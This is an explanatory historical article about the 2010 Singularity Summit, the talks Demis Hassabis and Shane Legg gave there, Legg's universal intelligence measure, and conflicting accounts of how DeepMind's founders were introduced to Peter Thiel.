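# The 2010 Singularity Summit and DeepMind's first funding

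## The Singularity Summit and the people who met there

DeepMind, the London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in January 2014, got its first outside money through contacts around the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the future of technology. The 2010 Summit took place at the Hyatt Regency in San Francisco on 14 and 15 August, and two of DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke there. Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist who gave money to the organisation behind the conference, became the main investor in their company. Accounts differ on how this happened. The journalist Hal Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google* (2019), wrote that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation and used his lecture as a pretext for a minute with Thiel. A *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, gives Legg a larger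 part. It says that he took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that ran it, and that Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to build Skype, invested only in later rounds, and for that reason he objected in an online comment to the sentence *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

### AGI, the singularity and funding rounds

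The founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the range of intellectual tasks humans can. A program that only translates or only recognises photographs does not count, however well it works. Legg and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had once employed him, brought the term into use in the early 2000s.

The singularity is the predicted point at which machines that improve themselves far exceed human intelligence. An AGI as good as its designers at designing machines could produce a better one, which could do the same, and each step might take less time than the last. Computers, unlike human brains, do not have to fit inside skulls or run on little energy. Hodson points out that the whole prediction rests on untested assumptions, so people's hopes or fears about it come close to religious belief.

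Speakers at the Summits used the word "singularity" in different ways. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known populariser of the idea, used it for a coming period of technological change so fast that it would transform human life irreversibly. He expected computers to pass the Turing test (to converse indistinguishably from a person) by 2029, according to the first Summit's press release, which Yudkowsky forwarded to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006). The next year, Yudkowsky gave a talk on three schools of thought about the singularity. Company heads have since begun using the word too. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines it as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution, and quotes Hassabis as saying humanity is in its "foothills".

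A young company raises money in funding rounds, issuing new shares at each round and selling them to outside investors. Founders and investors commonly label the rounds by letter, and Tallinn calls DeepMind's first round its Series A, with Series B and Series C after it. Dilution is the fall in an investor's percentage of a company when it issues new shares to others. If an investor holds 20 of a company's 100 shares and the company sells 25 new shares to someone else, the investor's holding drops from 20 per cent to 16 per cent, or 20 shares out of 125. The smaller percentage may well be worth more, since later investors in a promising company tend to pay more per share. An investor's percentage when a company stops being independent is therefore a poor guide to the percentage they first bought.

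### The Institute and its conference

According to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and it took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. The institute became known for a different purpose from the one it started with. According to a summary of Hagey (2025) in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten the singularity and only later became the leading proponent of the view that it would probably end in disaster.

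In 2006, the Institute's website still had passages promising to accelerate the singularity, its old purpose. A sceptical reader quoted several of them in the comments under *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, and asked why the Institute's members were in such a hurry if they thought disaster likely. Someone writing for the Institute answered that parts of the site were four or five years out of date. The Institute now aimed to find out whether "Friendly AI", a self-improving machine whose effects people could predict and accept, was possible, and to build it if it was. The reader conceded that he understood the Institute better but still found its enthusiasm odd. He had a point, which also applies to the audience of 2010, since a person could support the Institute because they thought AGI was dangerous or because they wanted it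 sooner.

The Institute's own page, MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, names the Institute, Kurzweil and Thiel as founders of the conference. Other accounts name Yudkowsky instead of the Institute, which makes little difference. Documents from 2006 credit more organizations. Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program, a degree programme on minds and computers, hosted the first Summit as a free one-day event on 13 May 2006. The press release lists six co-sponsors, including the Institute, Kurzweil's website and Thiel's hedge fund, Clarium Capital Management. When Fight Aging! called the Institute the main force behind the event, Tyler Emerson, the Institute's executive director, replied that this was only partly accurate and that the event was Stanford's. In the same message, he said Thiel had become involved partly because he was impressed by the Institute's aims and, above all, by Yudkowsky's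 work.

The Institute then ran the conference itself. Bailey (2007) reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* that about 600 people came to the second Summit, at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. The third was in San Jose. More than 800 people attended the fourth, in New York, and Forbes (2009) put the price of a weekend ticket at $498. The organisers expected up to 1,100 people in 2010, according to the Foresight Institute's *Join us at Singularity Summit Aug 14-15 on intelligence augmentation* (2010). Two more Summits followed before the Singularity Institute sold the conference to Singularity University, a separate organisation, at the end of 2012.

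Hodson describes Thiel as the billionaire who funded the Summit, which is roughly right for the early years but needs correcting for 2010. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's study of the Institute's tax filings, found that the conference was free until 2008, when the Institute started to charge for entry and take sponsors, and that in 2010 it brought in more than it cost. The study was written before its author had the 2010 filing, so the claim of a surplus probably came from the Institute's staff. They told Holden Karnofsky (2011), who interviewed them for the charity evaluator GiveWell, that the Summit brought in "slightly" more than it cost.

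By then Thiel was funding the Institute itself. It told Karnofsky that it had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year and that $250,000 of this, between a third and a half, came from Thiel. Three years earlier he had given $125,000, about as much as another donor, Robert Zahra, who gave $123,000. Without Thiel, the 2010 Summit could probably have covered its hotel bill, but the Institute, which organised it, would have been much smaller.

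The programme was broader than the name suggests. In 2006 the speakers included Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who works on threats to human survival, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who appeared by video link from Maine, and Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had doubts about the entire singularity scenario. Peter Norvig of Google and the roboticist Rodney Brooks spoke in 2007, and Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, spoke in 2008. The 2010 programme lists twenty talks and a panel. Its topics include regenerating mice, parrots and brain implants, and the professional sceptic James Randi is among the speakers.

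Speaking at the Summit did not imply agreement with the Institute. Karnofsky told the staff that many impressive people were loosely connected with the Institute, for instance through speaking at the Summit, but that few endorsed its mission. The staff replied that some did, and the two most prominent they could name were Thiel and Tallinn.

The organisers also promoted the Summit as a place to meet people. The 2010 invitation, reprinted in Fight Aging!'s *Reminder* (2010), offered scientists, enthusiasts and sceptics a "unique networking opportunity" and a directory of attendees. An events listing by the user michaelanissimov (2010), *Singularity Summit 2010*, ended with the line that the Summit "is where Founders meet". Conferences of every kind advertise themselves this way, but founders looking for an investor would still have been using the event as its organisers intended, even if Hassabis's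 lecture was a pretext, as Hodson believes.

### The founders and their backers

Hassabis was 34 in August 2010. He was born in London to a Greek Cypriot father and a Chinese Singaporean mother. He learnt chess at four and by thirteen ranked second in the world for his age. He started working in video games before university and, still in his teens, co-designed *Theme Park*, a simulation that sold millions of copies. After a computer science degree at Cambridge, he started his own studio, Elixir, in 1998. Its most ambitious game, a political simulation of a country, was much reduced by the time it came out and got lukewarm reviews. He closed the studio in 2005. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he showed that people with amnesia also have trouble imagining new experiences. Charles Matthews, who taught him the board game Go, told Hodson that by the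 age of twenty Hassabis had decided what he needed in place before he could work on AI at the level he wanted. He led DeepMind until August 2026, when he gave up day-to-day control.

Legg, a New Zealander, had a background in AI theory. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, grew out of work with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, on AIXI. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that could learn to act well in any computable environment if it had unlimited computing power. No one can build AIXI, but it gives a precise meaning to the idea of a machine more intelligent than any human. By 2009 Legg was also lecturing on the risks of AI.

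Legg also had ties to the Summit's organizers and speakers well before he spoke there. The Singularity Institute had awarded him a $10,000 prize for his doctoral work. Hutter spoke at the 2009 Summit. Goertzel, Legg's former employer, spoke every year from 2007 to 2010 and was for a time the Institute's director of research. Hassabis had no comparable links on record, which makes it easier to believe the version in which the connection came through Legg.

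Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met in 2009 as postdoctoral researchers at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, a University College London group that studies how brains process information. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, had known Hassabis through family since their schooldays, and later led the company's health care work. He does not appear among the speakers at the 2010 summit.

Thiel had made his fortune as a co-founder of PayPal, which eBay bought for $1.5 billion in 2002, and later co-founded the venture capital firm Founders Fund. He helped moderate the first Summit and spoke at the 2007, 2009 and 2011 Summits, but the 2010 programme does not list him. Hodson reports that in his 2009 talk, Thiel said he worried less about a robot uprising than about the singularity taking too long, because the economy needed new technology to avoid decline.

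Yudkowsky held nearly the opposite priority by then. He was the Institute's research fellow and main writer, and his long series of online essays on rationality, finished in 2009, gathered a readership around the website LessWrong. Tallinn became one of those readers, and his concern with AI risk began with Yudkowsky's writings. He was a donor to the Institute by early 2011 and spoke at the last two Summits, but the 2010 programme does not list him either. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* now lists both Tallinn and the Thiel Foundation among donors who have given at least $500,000.

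### How AGI stood in 2010

Most recollections agree that AGI was an embarrassing thing to work on. Legg has said that in the early 2000s, talking about it put a person on the lunatic fringe. Investors seem to have been just as dismissive. Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, reports that Luke Nosek of Founders Fund argued for backing DeepMind when most people saw AI as a dead end. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because he liked bets that others would not make.

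These are memories of a bet that paid off, and people who win such bets have reason to exaggerate how unlikely success seemed. Karnofsky's notes from February 2011 are closer to the time and a little more mixed. He remarked that the people best placed to judge the Institute's arguments were more or less ignoring them, but he meant its arguments about dangerous AI and its plan for a safe one, a narrower question than whether AGI was worth pursuing. The Institute's staff mentioned an AGI conference that they described as Google's, which Yudkowsky was going to that year, and an acquaintance whom Google had hired for what they called its AGI team.

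So the subject had some acceptance at at least one large company, and a few academics, including Hutter, worked on it openly. A start-up was in a weaker position because it had to find an investor who would not dismiss the subject as soon as it came up. Thiel had been helping to pay for public discussion of the idea since 2006.

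## What Hassabis and Legg presented in August 2010

At the 2010 Summit, Hassabis spoke about how to build AGI, and Legg about how to measure a program's intelligence. Neither lecture quite fitted the theme of intelligence augmentation, the use of technology to improve human minds, which the organisers had announced in *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010).

A fair number of records from the time survive. MIRI's list of the talks has audio of both lectures and a transcript of Hassabis's. Videos of both went online that year, and the LessWrong post *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) collected the links. One viewer complained there that the camera stayed on Hassabis while he explained a graph, and someone later posted a version with the slides. Hassabis also gave an interview two days before he spoke, and an audience member wrote up Legg's talk two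 days after the conference closed. An archived copy of Legg's blog has a long post on AGI from the turn of 2010, which shows what he thought some months before the talk. The British company register has the dates of DeepMind's legal formation.

The fullest description of Hassabis's lecture is Hodson's, published nine years later. Hodson probably worked from the video, since Hassabis refused to talk to him and he describes Hassabis's maroon jumper and the layout of the first slide. He gives the lecture's title as "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", while MIRI lists it as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI". He also mentions a talk called "Replacing Our Bodies" that is missing from MIRI's list, so he may have used an earlier version of the programme.

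### Hassabis on rules, wiring and methods

Hassabis began a sentence about different approaches to building something, paused, and then said "AGI". Hodson interprets the pause as Hassabis realizing that he had just stated his ambition aloud, though nervous speakers pause for many reasons. Hassabis went on to say that scientists had so far approached AGI from two directions, and that he thought both were wrong.

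One was symbolic AI, in which researchers try to write down all the rules a machine would need to think. A program for medical diagnosis, for example, might contain thousands of rules linking symptoms to diseases. The approach was popular in the 1980s and 1990s but did not deliver what its supporters wanted. Hassabis said this was because the brain's mental architecture is too subtle for anyone to describe with rules.

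In The Kurzweil Library's interview *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), he said that no good learning algorithm existed for getting from perceptual information to abstract information, "such as what a city is". Someone writing rules for recognising a city would probably start with buildings and population, but would soon have to deal with ruins, large suburbs and cities seen from the air at night. People recognise cities easily but cannot list the rules they follow, so a programmer has no rules to copy.

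The other direction was to reproduce the brain's physical networks in a computer. Hassabis objected to the scale of the job, which he compared to mapping every star in the universe. In the interview he named two projects of this kind, IBM's SyNAPSE and the Swiss Blue Brain, and said their method was at least 50 years away from AGI. He also objected that such projects study the brain at the wrong level. Someone trying to learn how Microsoft Excel works would learn very little by opening a computer and watching the transistors, because the same transistors run every other program.

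The second objection is more interesting because better microscopes and faster computers would not remove it. But it does not apply to someone who only wants a working copy of a brain, since a person can copy Excel onto another machine without knowing how a spreadsheet calculates. Only the argument from scale applies to that kind of project, and other speakers at the Summit disagreed about scale. Terry Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist, gave a talk called "Reverse-engineering brains is within reach" and debated the biologist Dennis Bray on whether realistic emulation of biological systems would come soon.

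Hassabis proposed a middle course, in which AGI researchers would find out what general methods the brain uses to process information and then write software that uses the same methods. He called this the systems level, and told the Kurzweil Library that he was interested in "the brain's algorithms" and not in the neurons, synapses and chemicals that carry them out. He did not think a machine had to run these algorithms the way a brain does, because brains and silicon have different constraints.

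Hassabis thought new instruments had made this kind of research possible. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) shows which parts of a living brain are active while a person does a task, and electrodes can record the activity of single cells. He also pointed to an existing model, HMAX, a vision system that Tomaso Poggio had developed at MIT and that Hassabis considered the best of its time. He granted that learning systems loosely inspired by the brain, such as deep belief nets (networks of many layers that find patterns in raw data), were getting good at perception, but nobody knew how to get from perception to concepts.

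He gave memory replay as an example of a method worth borrowing from the brain. He told the audience that recent studies showed the brain replays experiences during sleep and derives general principles from them. This bears on the problem of concepts. If a person visits Paris, Cairo and Lima, replaying the memories could let the brain keep what the three cities have in common and drop the rest. A program could do something similar by storing its experiences and learning from each one many times instead of once.

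Hodson connects this with reinforcement learning, the technique DeepMind later concentrated on, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The connection is fair, because DeepMind's programs did replay their experiences. But Hodson was writing after the company's success, and writers who know how a story turned out tend to pick the part of an old lecture that predicts it. In the interview that the Kurzweil Library published, Hassabis did not mention sleep and talked mostly about how to get from seeing an image to thinking about it.

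The Kurzweil Library promised its readers a "blueprint", but Hassabis had only a direction for research and one or two examples. A sceptic could reasonably ask how a few facts about the brain help someone who does not understand the whole of it. The best answer is in Legg's blog post from the turn of the year, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. Legg had spent 2009 among neuroscientists and had learnt that the brain uses a form of temporal difference learning. In this method, a learner predicts how much reward is coming, predicts again a moment later when it knows slightly more, and uses the second prediction to correct the first. Machine learning researchers already had algorithms of this sort, but people had often told Legg that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI. He argued that if the only known general intelligence relies on it, then it can be part of a working design. Each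 such hint rules out many possible designs, so a modest number of hints could shorten the search a great deal.

Legg was less hopeful about the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which he called "the really tough nut to crack". He suspected that neuroscientists who studied it would not help AGI much for at least five years, and guessed that machine learning would produce something to fill the cortex's role first. If he was right, the brain was a good guide to learning from reward but, for the time being, a poor guide to much else. The two founders agreed on the general approach, but Legg expected more of the answer to come from computer science than Hodson's version of the lecture suggests.

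### Legg's universal measure

MIRI lists Legg's lecture as "Universal measures of intelligence". An audience member's blog post of 17 August, *quantifying artificial intelligence* (2010), recounts the lecture and calls it the most interesting talk of the Summit. Legg described the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), a test that runs a program through more than a thousand small environments and scores it automatically. He also showed a formula that he believed was a rigorous definition of intelligence.

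The blogger does not write the formula out, but he mentions a set of possible environments and a term that applies Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief. Both belong to a measure that Legg had been developing with his doctoral supervisor for at least five years. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005) informally defines intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) explains that they arrived at the mathematical version by collecting experts' definitions of human intelligence and formalising what these had in common. They wanted a definition that would also work for machines very unlike people.

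An environment, in this theory, is anything that an agent can act on and that responds with observations and rewards. A game of chess is one, and so is a maze. The score of an agent, π, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale with a maximum of 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, and stands for how complicated it is. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the Occam term. With every extra bit of complexity an environment counts half as much, so one that takes 20 bits to describe has about a thousandth of the weight of one that takes 10.

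Two environments are enough to show how it works. In both, the agent presses a left or a right button 100 times and gets 0.01 for each correct press. In environment A, left is always correct. In environment B, left is correct twice, then right twice, and so on. Suppose the shortest program for A is 2 bits long and the shortest for B is 3 bits (real programs would be much longer). A then has a weight of 0.25 and B has 0.125. Now consider three agents. The first always presses left, the second repeats the pattern left, left, right, right, and the third starts by guessing but works out the pattern and makes 90 correct presses in either environment.

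| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.3125 |
| Always plays the pattern | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 1.0 = 0.25 |
| Learns as it goes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.3375 |

The learner has the highest overall score, although it is not the best agent in either A or B. The two agents with fixed habits would tie at 0.75 on an unweighted average, so the one that is good at the simpler environment ranks higher only because that environment has more weight. With more environments, the learner's lead would grow as long as it could learn those too, because a fixed habit that suits one environment will fail in most others.

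The weights depend on the language in which the programs are written, because the same program can be shorter in one language than in another. A language with a single short command for "two left, two right" could make B the simpler environment. If the weights in the example change places, the agent that plays the pattern scores 0.3125 and the one that always presses left scores 0.25, although neither has become more or less capable. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, had shown that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of universal Turing machine, the mathematical counterpart of the programming language. Giving every environment the same weight does not help either. Hibbard proved a "no free lunch" result for a finite version of the measure. In results of this kind, no agent beats any other on average over all possible environments,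 because for each environment that rewards a habit there is another that punishes it.

No one can calculate any agent's exact score, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for finding the shortest program. AIQ was Legg's attempt at a test that researchers could run. He tried it on Monte-Carlo AIXI, a practical version of the ideal agent AIXI that samples some possible futures instead of considering all of them. Legg told the audience that he had done much of the work in the previous week, and that specifying the environments exactly would take a 50-page paper.

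The blogger saw that the missing detail mattered a lot, since environments that happened to suit Monte-Carlo AIXI would inflate its score. Legg gave two reasons for some confidence in his choice. Different subsets of the environments produced roughly similar results, and a human who took a small part of the test found some of it easy, some very hard and some impossible to understand. The first reason shows that the test gives consistent results, but consistent results can still be wrong. The second shows, on the evidence of one person, that the environments vary widely in difficulty. Neither shows whether agents that do well on the test also do well in the real world.

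Whatever its faults, such a test could help Legg predict when AGI would arrive. In his blog post he had forecast roughly human-level AGI, with 2025 as the most likely year, 2028 as the average of his estimates and a 90 per cent chance that it would come between 2018 and 2036. He thought computing power would probably not be the obstacle, so the date depended on how quickly researchers found the right algorithms, which nobody had a good way to measure. The blogger suggested that, after a few more months of work, AIQ might be used to measure this by plotting the best program's score each year against the scores of clever humans.

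### Danger in the two lectures

Hodson reports no warning about AI in Hassabis's lecture, and the blogger attributes none to Legg. Hassabis did not raise the subject in his interview with the Kurzweil Library either. Danger was therefore probably not a main theme of either talk. But both accounts of the lectures are summaries and may omit a brief mention, so only the recordings could show that neither man mentioned it.

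The blogger saw a danger in AIQ, but this was his own idea, not the speaker's. Genetic programming makes random changes to programs, keeps those that score best on some test and repeats the process. He thought that with AIQ as the test and enough computing power, it would probably produce a superhuman intelligence that was "almost certainly unfriendly to humans". He was confident that nobody had that much computing power yet, but expected to become less confident with time.

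People at the Summit certainly discussed the danger of AI that weekend. Big Think's report from a reception at the start of the event quoted Michael Vassar, the president of the Singularity Institute, as saying that people and everyone they loved would either be "killed by robots" or live forever. The roboticist David Hanson gave a talk on what he called the key to friendly AI. Legg also joined Yudkowsky, Goertzel and the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby for a panel on "Narrow and General Intelligence". Because Yudkowsky took part, the panel seems a more likely place for an exchange about danger than Legg's lecture on measurement.

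In the comments under Legg's blog post, a reader named Carl Shulman pointed out that Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, strongly disagreed with Legg's forecast. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right." He did not say why he hoped his forecast was too early, but the reply is a small sign that he did not want AGI as soon as possible.

### From the lecture to the company

According to the Kurzweil Library, Hassabis was due to speak on Saturday 14 August. His opening slide had a blue swirl in the lower right-hand corner with the word "DeepMind" under it, which Hodson calls the first public reference to the company. Two days before, the Kurzweil Library had introduced Hassabis as a research fellow at University College London, and he had described the work as something he and his colleagues there were doing. He said "our plan" was to implement the brain's algorithms in an AGI system,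 and did not mention a company.

There was not yet a company to mention. The *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* from Companies House, the British register of companies, dates the company's incorporation to 23 September 2010, 40 days after the lecture. It was then called Friars 2022 Limited. It became DeepMind Technologies Limited on 15 November, the day Hodson says Hassabis officially founded it, so the two dates do not conflict. DeepMind's first accounts, its *Unaudited Financial Statements* (2012), run from 23 September.

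Friars 2022 appears to have been a shelf company, one that lawyers or agents register under a placeholder name and pass on when a client needs it. Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* lists the appointments of Hassabis as a director and Suleyman as company secretary on 8 December. On the same day, a director called Tom Pickthorn and a firm called M&R Secretarial Services left, and the company gave up its registered address in Cambridge. If it was a shelf company, someone may have registered it in September without having Hassabis in mind, and the 40 days don't show how fast he moved after the Summit. The change of name on 15 November is the first entry that clearly belongs to DeepMind.

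The register also does not reliably show who the founders were. Companies House has no filing of Legg's appointment as a director until 27 January 2012, more than a year after Hassabis's.

The logo is more useful than any of the filings for judging what the Summit contributed, because it shows that Hassabis had a name and a design for the company before he walked on stage. He therefore did not get the idea of starting it from anyone he met that weekend. A meeting in San Francisco may have brought the money that let the plan go ahead, or the plan would have gone ahead by November anyway. The dates fit both possibilities equally well. Recordings and filings cannot settle this, because conference microphones pick up the lectures and not the conversations afterwards. Evidence for Hodson's claim that the lecture was a pretext for meeting Thiel has to come from the people who took part in the private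 conversation or from those they told.

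## How the founders were introduced to Peter Thiel

Hassabis got Thiel's attention by talking about chess, and pitched DeepMind to him the next day. Two detailed descriptions of the meeting agree on this but put the first conversation in different places. Other writers add a go-between, usually Yudkowsky, or credit a year of effort by Hassabis. Most of these versions are compatible, but several probably originated with Hassabis, so this is weaker confirmation than it looks.

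### The versions

Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) summarised one account, which The New York Times published in December 2023. Hassabis arrived at a party at Thiel's home with a plan to impress him. He told Thiel that the best chess players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, even though the two pieces have the same value. Thiel agreed to meet him, Legg and Suleyman the next day, and later invested about $2.25 million. Hassabis told the Times that he had prepared for the meeting for a year. He chose chess as his "unique hook" because he knew Thiel loved the game.

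Sebastian Mallaby told the story differently in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, at an event for his biography of Hassabis. In his telling, Hassabis met Thiel at the Summit and remarked that chess was all about the balance between the bishop and the knight, but didn't mention his company. Thiel found him interesting and invited him to his house the next day, where Hassabis made "the real pitch".

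Mallaby mentioned no go-between at the launch, but if *Book Review* summarizes his book correctly, he writes there that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Keach Hagey also says Yudkowsky was involved, in an article taken from *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of OpenAI head Sam Altman. An AI-generated abstract of Hagey's article credits Yudkowsky with "facilitating DeepMind's connection with Thiel". Alton is about as vague in *The end is nigh*, an article for the Spectator, saying that Yudkowsky played "a role" in introducing the founders to their first funder.

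Hodson's account of 2019, with its year-long search for an invitation, is the oldest of the group and relies largely on anonymous sources.

| Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How did Hassabis get to the Summit? | He tried for a year to get an invitation | Hodson |
| | Legg took him | *Book Review* |
| Who introduced the founders to Thiel? | Yudkowsky | *Book Review* |
| | Yudkowsky helped | Hagey; Alton |
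| Where did Hassabis first talk to Thiel? | At a party at Thiel's home | Business Insider |
| | At the Summit | Council on Foreign Relations |
| What happened the next day? | Thiel was to meet all three founders | Business Insider |
| | Hassabis made his pitch at Thiel's house | Council on Foreign Relations |

### The bishop and the knight

Beginners learn to value chess pieces in pawns. A queen is worth about nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or a knight three. On this scale, a player who gives up a bishop to capture a knight has neither gained nor lost anything.

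The two pieces have little else in common. A bishop moves diagonally as far as the way is clear, so it can cross an empty board from corner to corner in one move. A knight needs six moves to do the same. But a bishop that starts on a white square can reach only the 32 white squares, so the opponent can keep pieces safe from it by putting them on black ones. A knight moves in an L shape, two squares in one direction and one to the side, and jumps over anything in between. It is slow, but it can eventually reach all 64 squares.

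Whether a bishop or a knight is better depends mostly on the pawns. When most of the central pawns are gone, the bishop has long open diagonals and is usually more useful than the knight. When the central pawns block each other, they also obstruct the bishop, while the knight can jump over them. Swapping a bishop for a knight, though even on points, therefore gives the players opposite aims. The player with the bishop wants to exchange pawns and open the board, while the player with the knight wants to keep it closed. The value of three points given to each piece is a rough average over many positions, and strong players recognise when it doesn't apply.

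Mallaby has Hassabis claim that chess is "all about" this balance, which is an exaggeration, since plenty of games end before it matters. The milder wording in Business Insider is easier to defend. The difference between the two versions suggests that nobody remembers the exact sentence after thirteen years or more. An exaggerated version may even have worked better, because it would have given Thiel, a good player, something to argue with. The host of Mallaby's event remarked that Thiel had been a chess champion too, and Mallaby agreed.

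Mallaby thought it clever of Hassabis not to mention the company. An investor as well known as Thiel presumably hears many pitches at parties and knows how to avoid them. If Hassabis expected only a minute with him, as Hodson writes, he could not have explained AGI, the brain's algorithms and the case for a new company. A remark about bishops and knights only had to interest Thiel enough to make him want a longer conversation.

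Chess had another advantage as a subject. Thiel could tell within a few sentences whether Hassabis understood it, but he had no easy way of checking whether Hassabis understood the brain. People tend to give a stranger more time if he is unusually good at something they care about, and Thiel could see that Hassabis was, even though this was no evidence that DeepMind would work.

Hassabis cannot have needed a year to think of the remark, since any introductory book on chess compares the two pieces. If he did spend a year preparing, most of it must have gone into learning about Thiel and finding a way to meet him.

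### The invitation

Hassabis had a reason to look for money far from home. He had tried London investors in the late 1990s, when he was setting up his games studio. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that a self-described venture capitalist took Hassabis to lunch, gave him far too much to drink, and then offered him a job as a currency trader because someone who played chess must be bright. By 2010 Hassabis had heard that there were real venture capitalists in California.

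Hassabis seems to have known very little about the people at the Summit. His biographer, Mallaby, thought that he had first visited America as a postdoctoral researcher, only a year or so before the Summit. A writer for UnHerd, a British online magazine, noted from the biography that Hassabis, unlike the others there, did not know Ray Kurzweil's books. He is therefore unlikely to have found the Summit through a private interest in the singularity.

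Legg already had ties to the Institute and could have told Hassabis about the Summit. *Book Review* describes Legg as Hassabis's link to a new scene and places Kurzweil, Hutter and Yudkowsky in it. Its claim that Legg got himself and Hassabis to the Summit fits what other records show about who knew whom.

In Hodson's version, Hassabis did the work, but this conflicts with the reviewer's version only if Hodson meant that Hassabis did it alone. Perhaps Hassabis wanted an invitation for a year and Legg was the one who got it.

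It is still unclear why the introduction took so long, since the Institute already thought well of Legg and he could presumably have just asked for one. One possible reason is that the Summit took place only once a year. Hassabis and Legg met in 2009, and both Thiel and Hutter spoke at that year's Summit in New York. If the founders learnt about Thiel's connection with the conference around then, they would have had to wait until the following August for the next one. They might later have remembered spending a year trying to meet him, though much of that time would have been spent waiting for the Summit.

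The accounts also differ on how Hassabis spent the year. Hodson writes that he spent it getting the invitation, while Hassabis told the Times that he spent it preparing for the meeting. Hassabis refused to talk to Hodson, so Hodson must have got the detail from someone else or from something Hassabis had said in public. Both versions may well come from the same recollection, in which case Hodson's article does not confirm what Hassabis told the Times.

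Michael Vassar, the Institute's president at the time, is the obvious person to ask who proposed the two speakers and when. His answer would show whether the founders had to push for a place or the Institute was glad to have them. The Institute was probably glad to have Legg, given his standing there. Hassabis was also a reasonable choice, since he was a neuroscientist with a record in games and the organisers wanted talks on improving the human mind.

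### The introduction

Yudkowsky was well placed to introduce people to Thiel. His work had helped draw Thiel to the Institute, and he and Legg were on a panel together that weekend. None of this proves that he made the introduction, but the story doesn't require any unlikely coincidences.

The accounts differ on how large a role Yudkowsky played. Only the reviewer of Mallaby's book describes an outright introduction. The abstract of Hagey and the sentence in Alton would also be true if he had only recommended the founders to Thiel by email or got them invited to a party.

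The significance of the chess story depends on how Yudkowsky made the introduction. If he had written to Thiel beforehand, Thiel would have known that Hassabis had a company and was probably looking for money, and Hassabis's silence on the subject would have been good manners more than a clever trick. If Yudkowsky only introduced the founders by name in person, Hassabis still had to keep Thiel interested, and the remark about chess would have mattered much more.

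An introduction from someone Thiel respected would have got Hassabis a moment of Thiel's attention, but he still needed something to say that would keep it.

The two accounts differ on who deserves credit. In the Times version, as Business Insider relays it, Hassabis succeeds through his own preparation, without help. In the reviewer's version, he depends on Legg, whom he had known for about a year, and on Yudkowsky, whom he had only just met. People who tell a story about their own success often leave out those who helped them, usually because it makes the story shorter. Hassabis's quoted words don't mention Yudkowsky, but for this reason that is only weak evidence against an introduction.

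Yudkowsky's own interest in the matter is harder to judge. Having helped DeepMind find its first investor is awkward for him given his later warnings about AGI, so if the claim came from him, he had some reason to keep quiet about it. But Alton lists the introduction among the signs of Yudkowsky's influence, next to Altman's statement that he was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky could regret that influence and still not mind people knowing how large it was.

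### The party or the conference

The sources conflict most clearly over where Hassabis first spoke to Thiel. Business Insider places their conversation about chess at Thiel's home and does not say where they met the next day. Mallaby places the chess conversation at the Summit and the next day's pitch at Thiel's home. Both accounts could be literally true only if Hassabis made the same remark to Thiel on two occasions, each followed by a meeting the next day.

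More likely, the party took place during the Summit weekend and Mallaby conflated the two. He was answering a question about where DeepMind's money came from, in front of an audience that had come to hear about Hassabis's whole life. He corrected himself partway through the story, beginning a sentence with "the next day" and then going back to say that Thiel had invited Hassabis to his house. Someone speaking this way could easily say that two people met at a conference when they met at a party that one of its backers gave for it. Thiel would then have invited Hassabis to come back to the house the next day.

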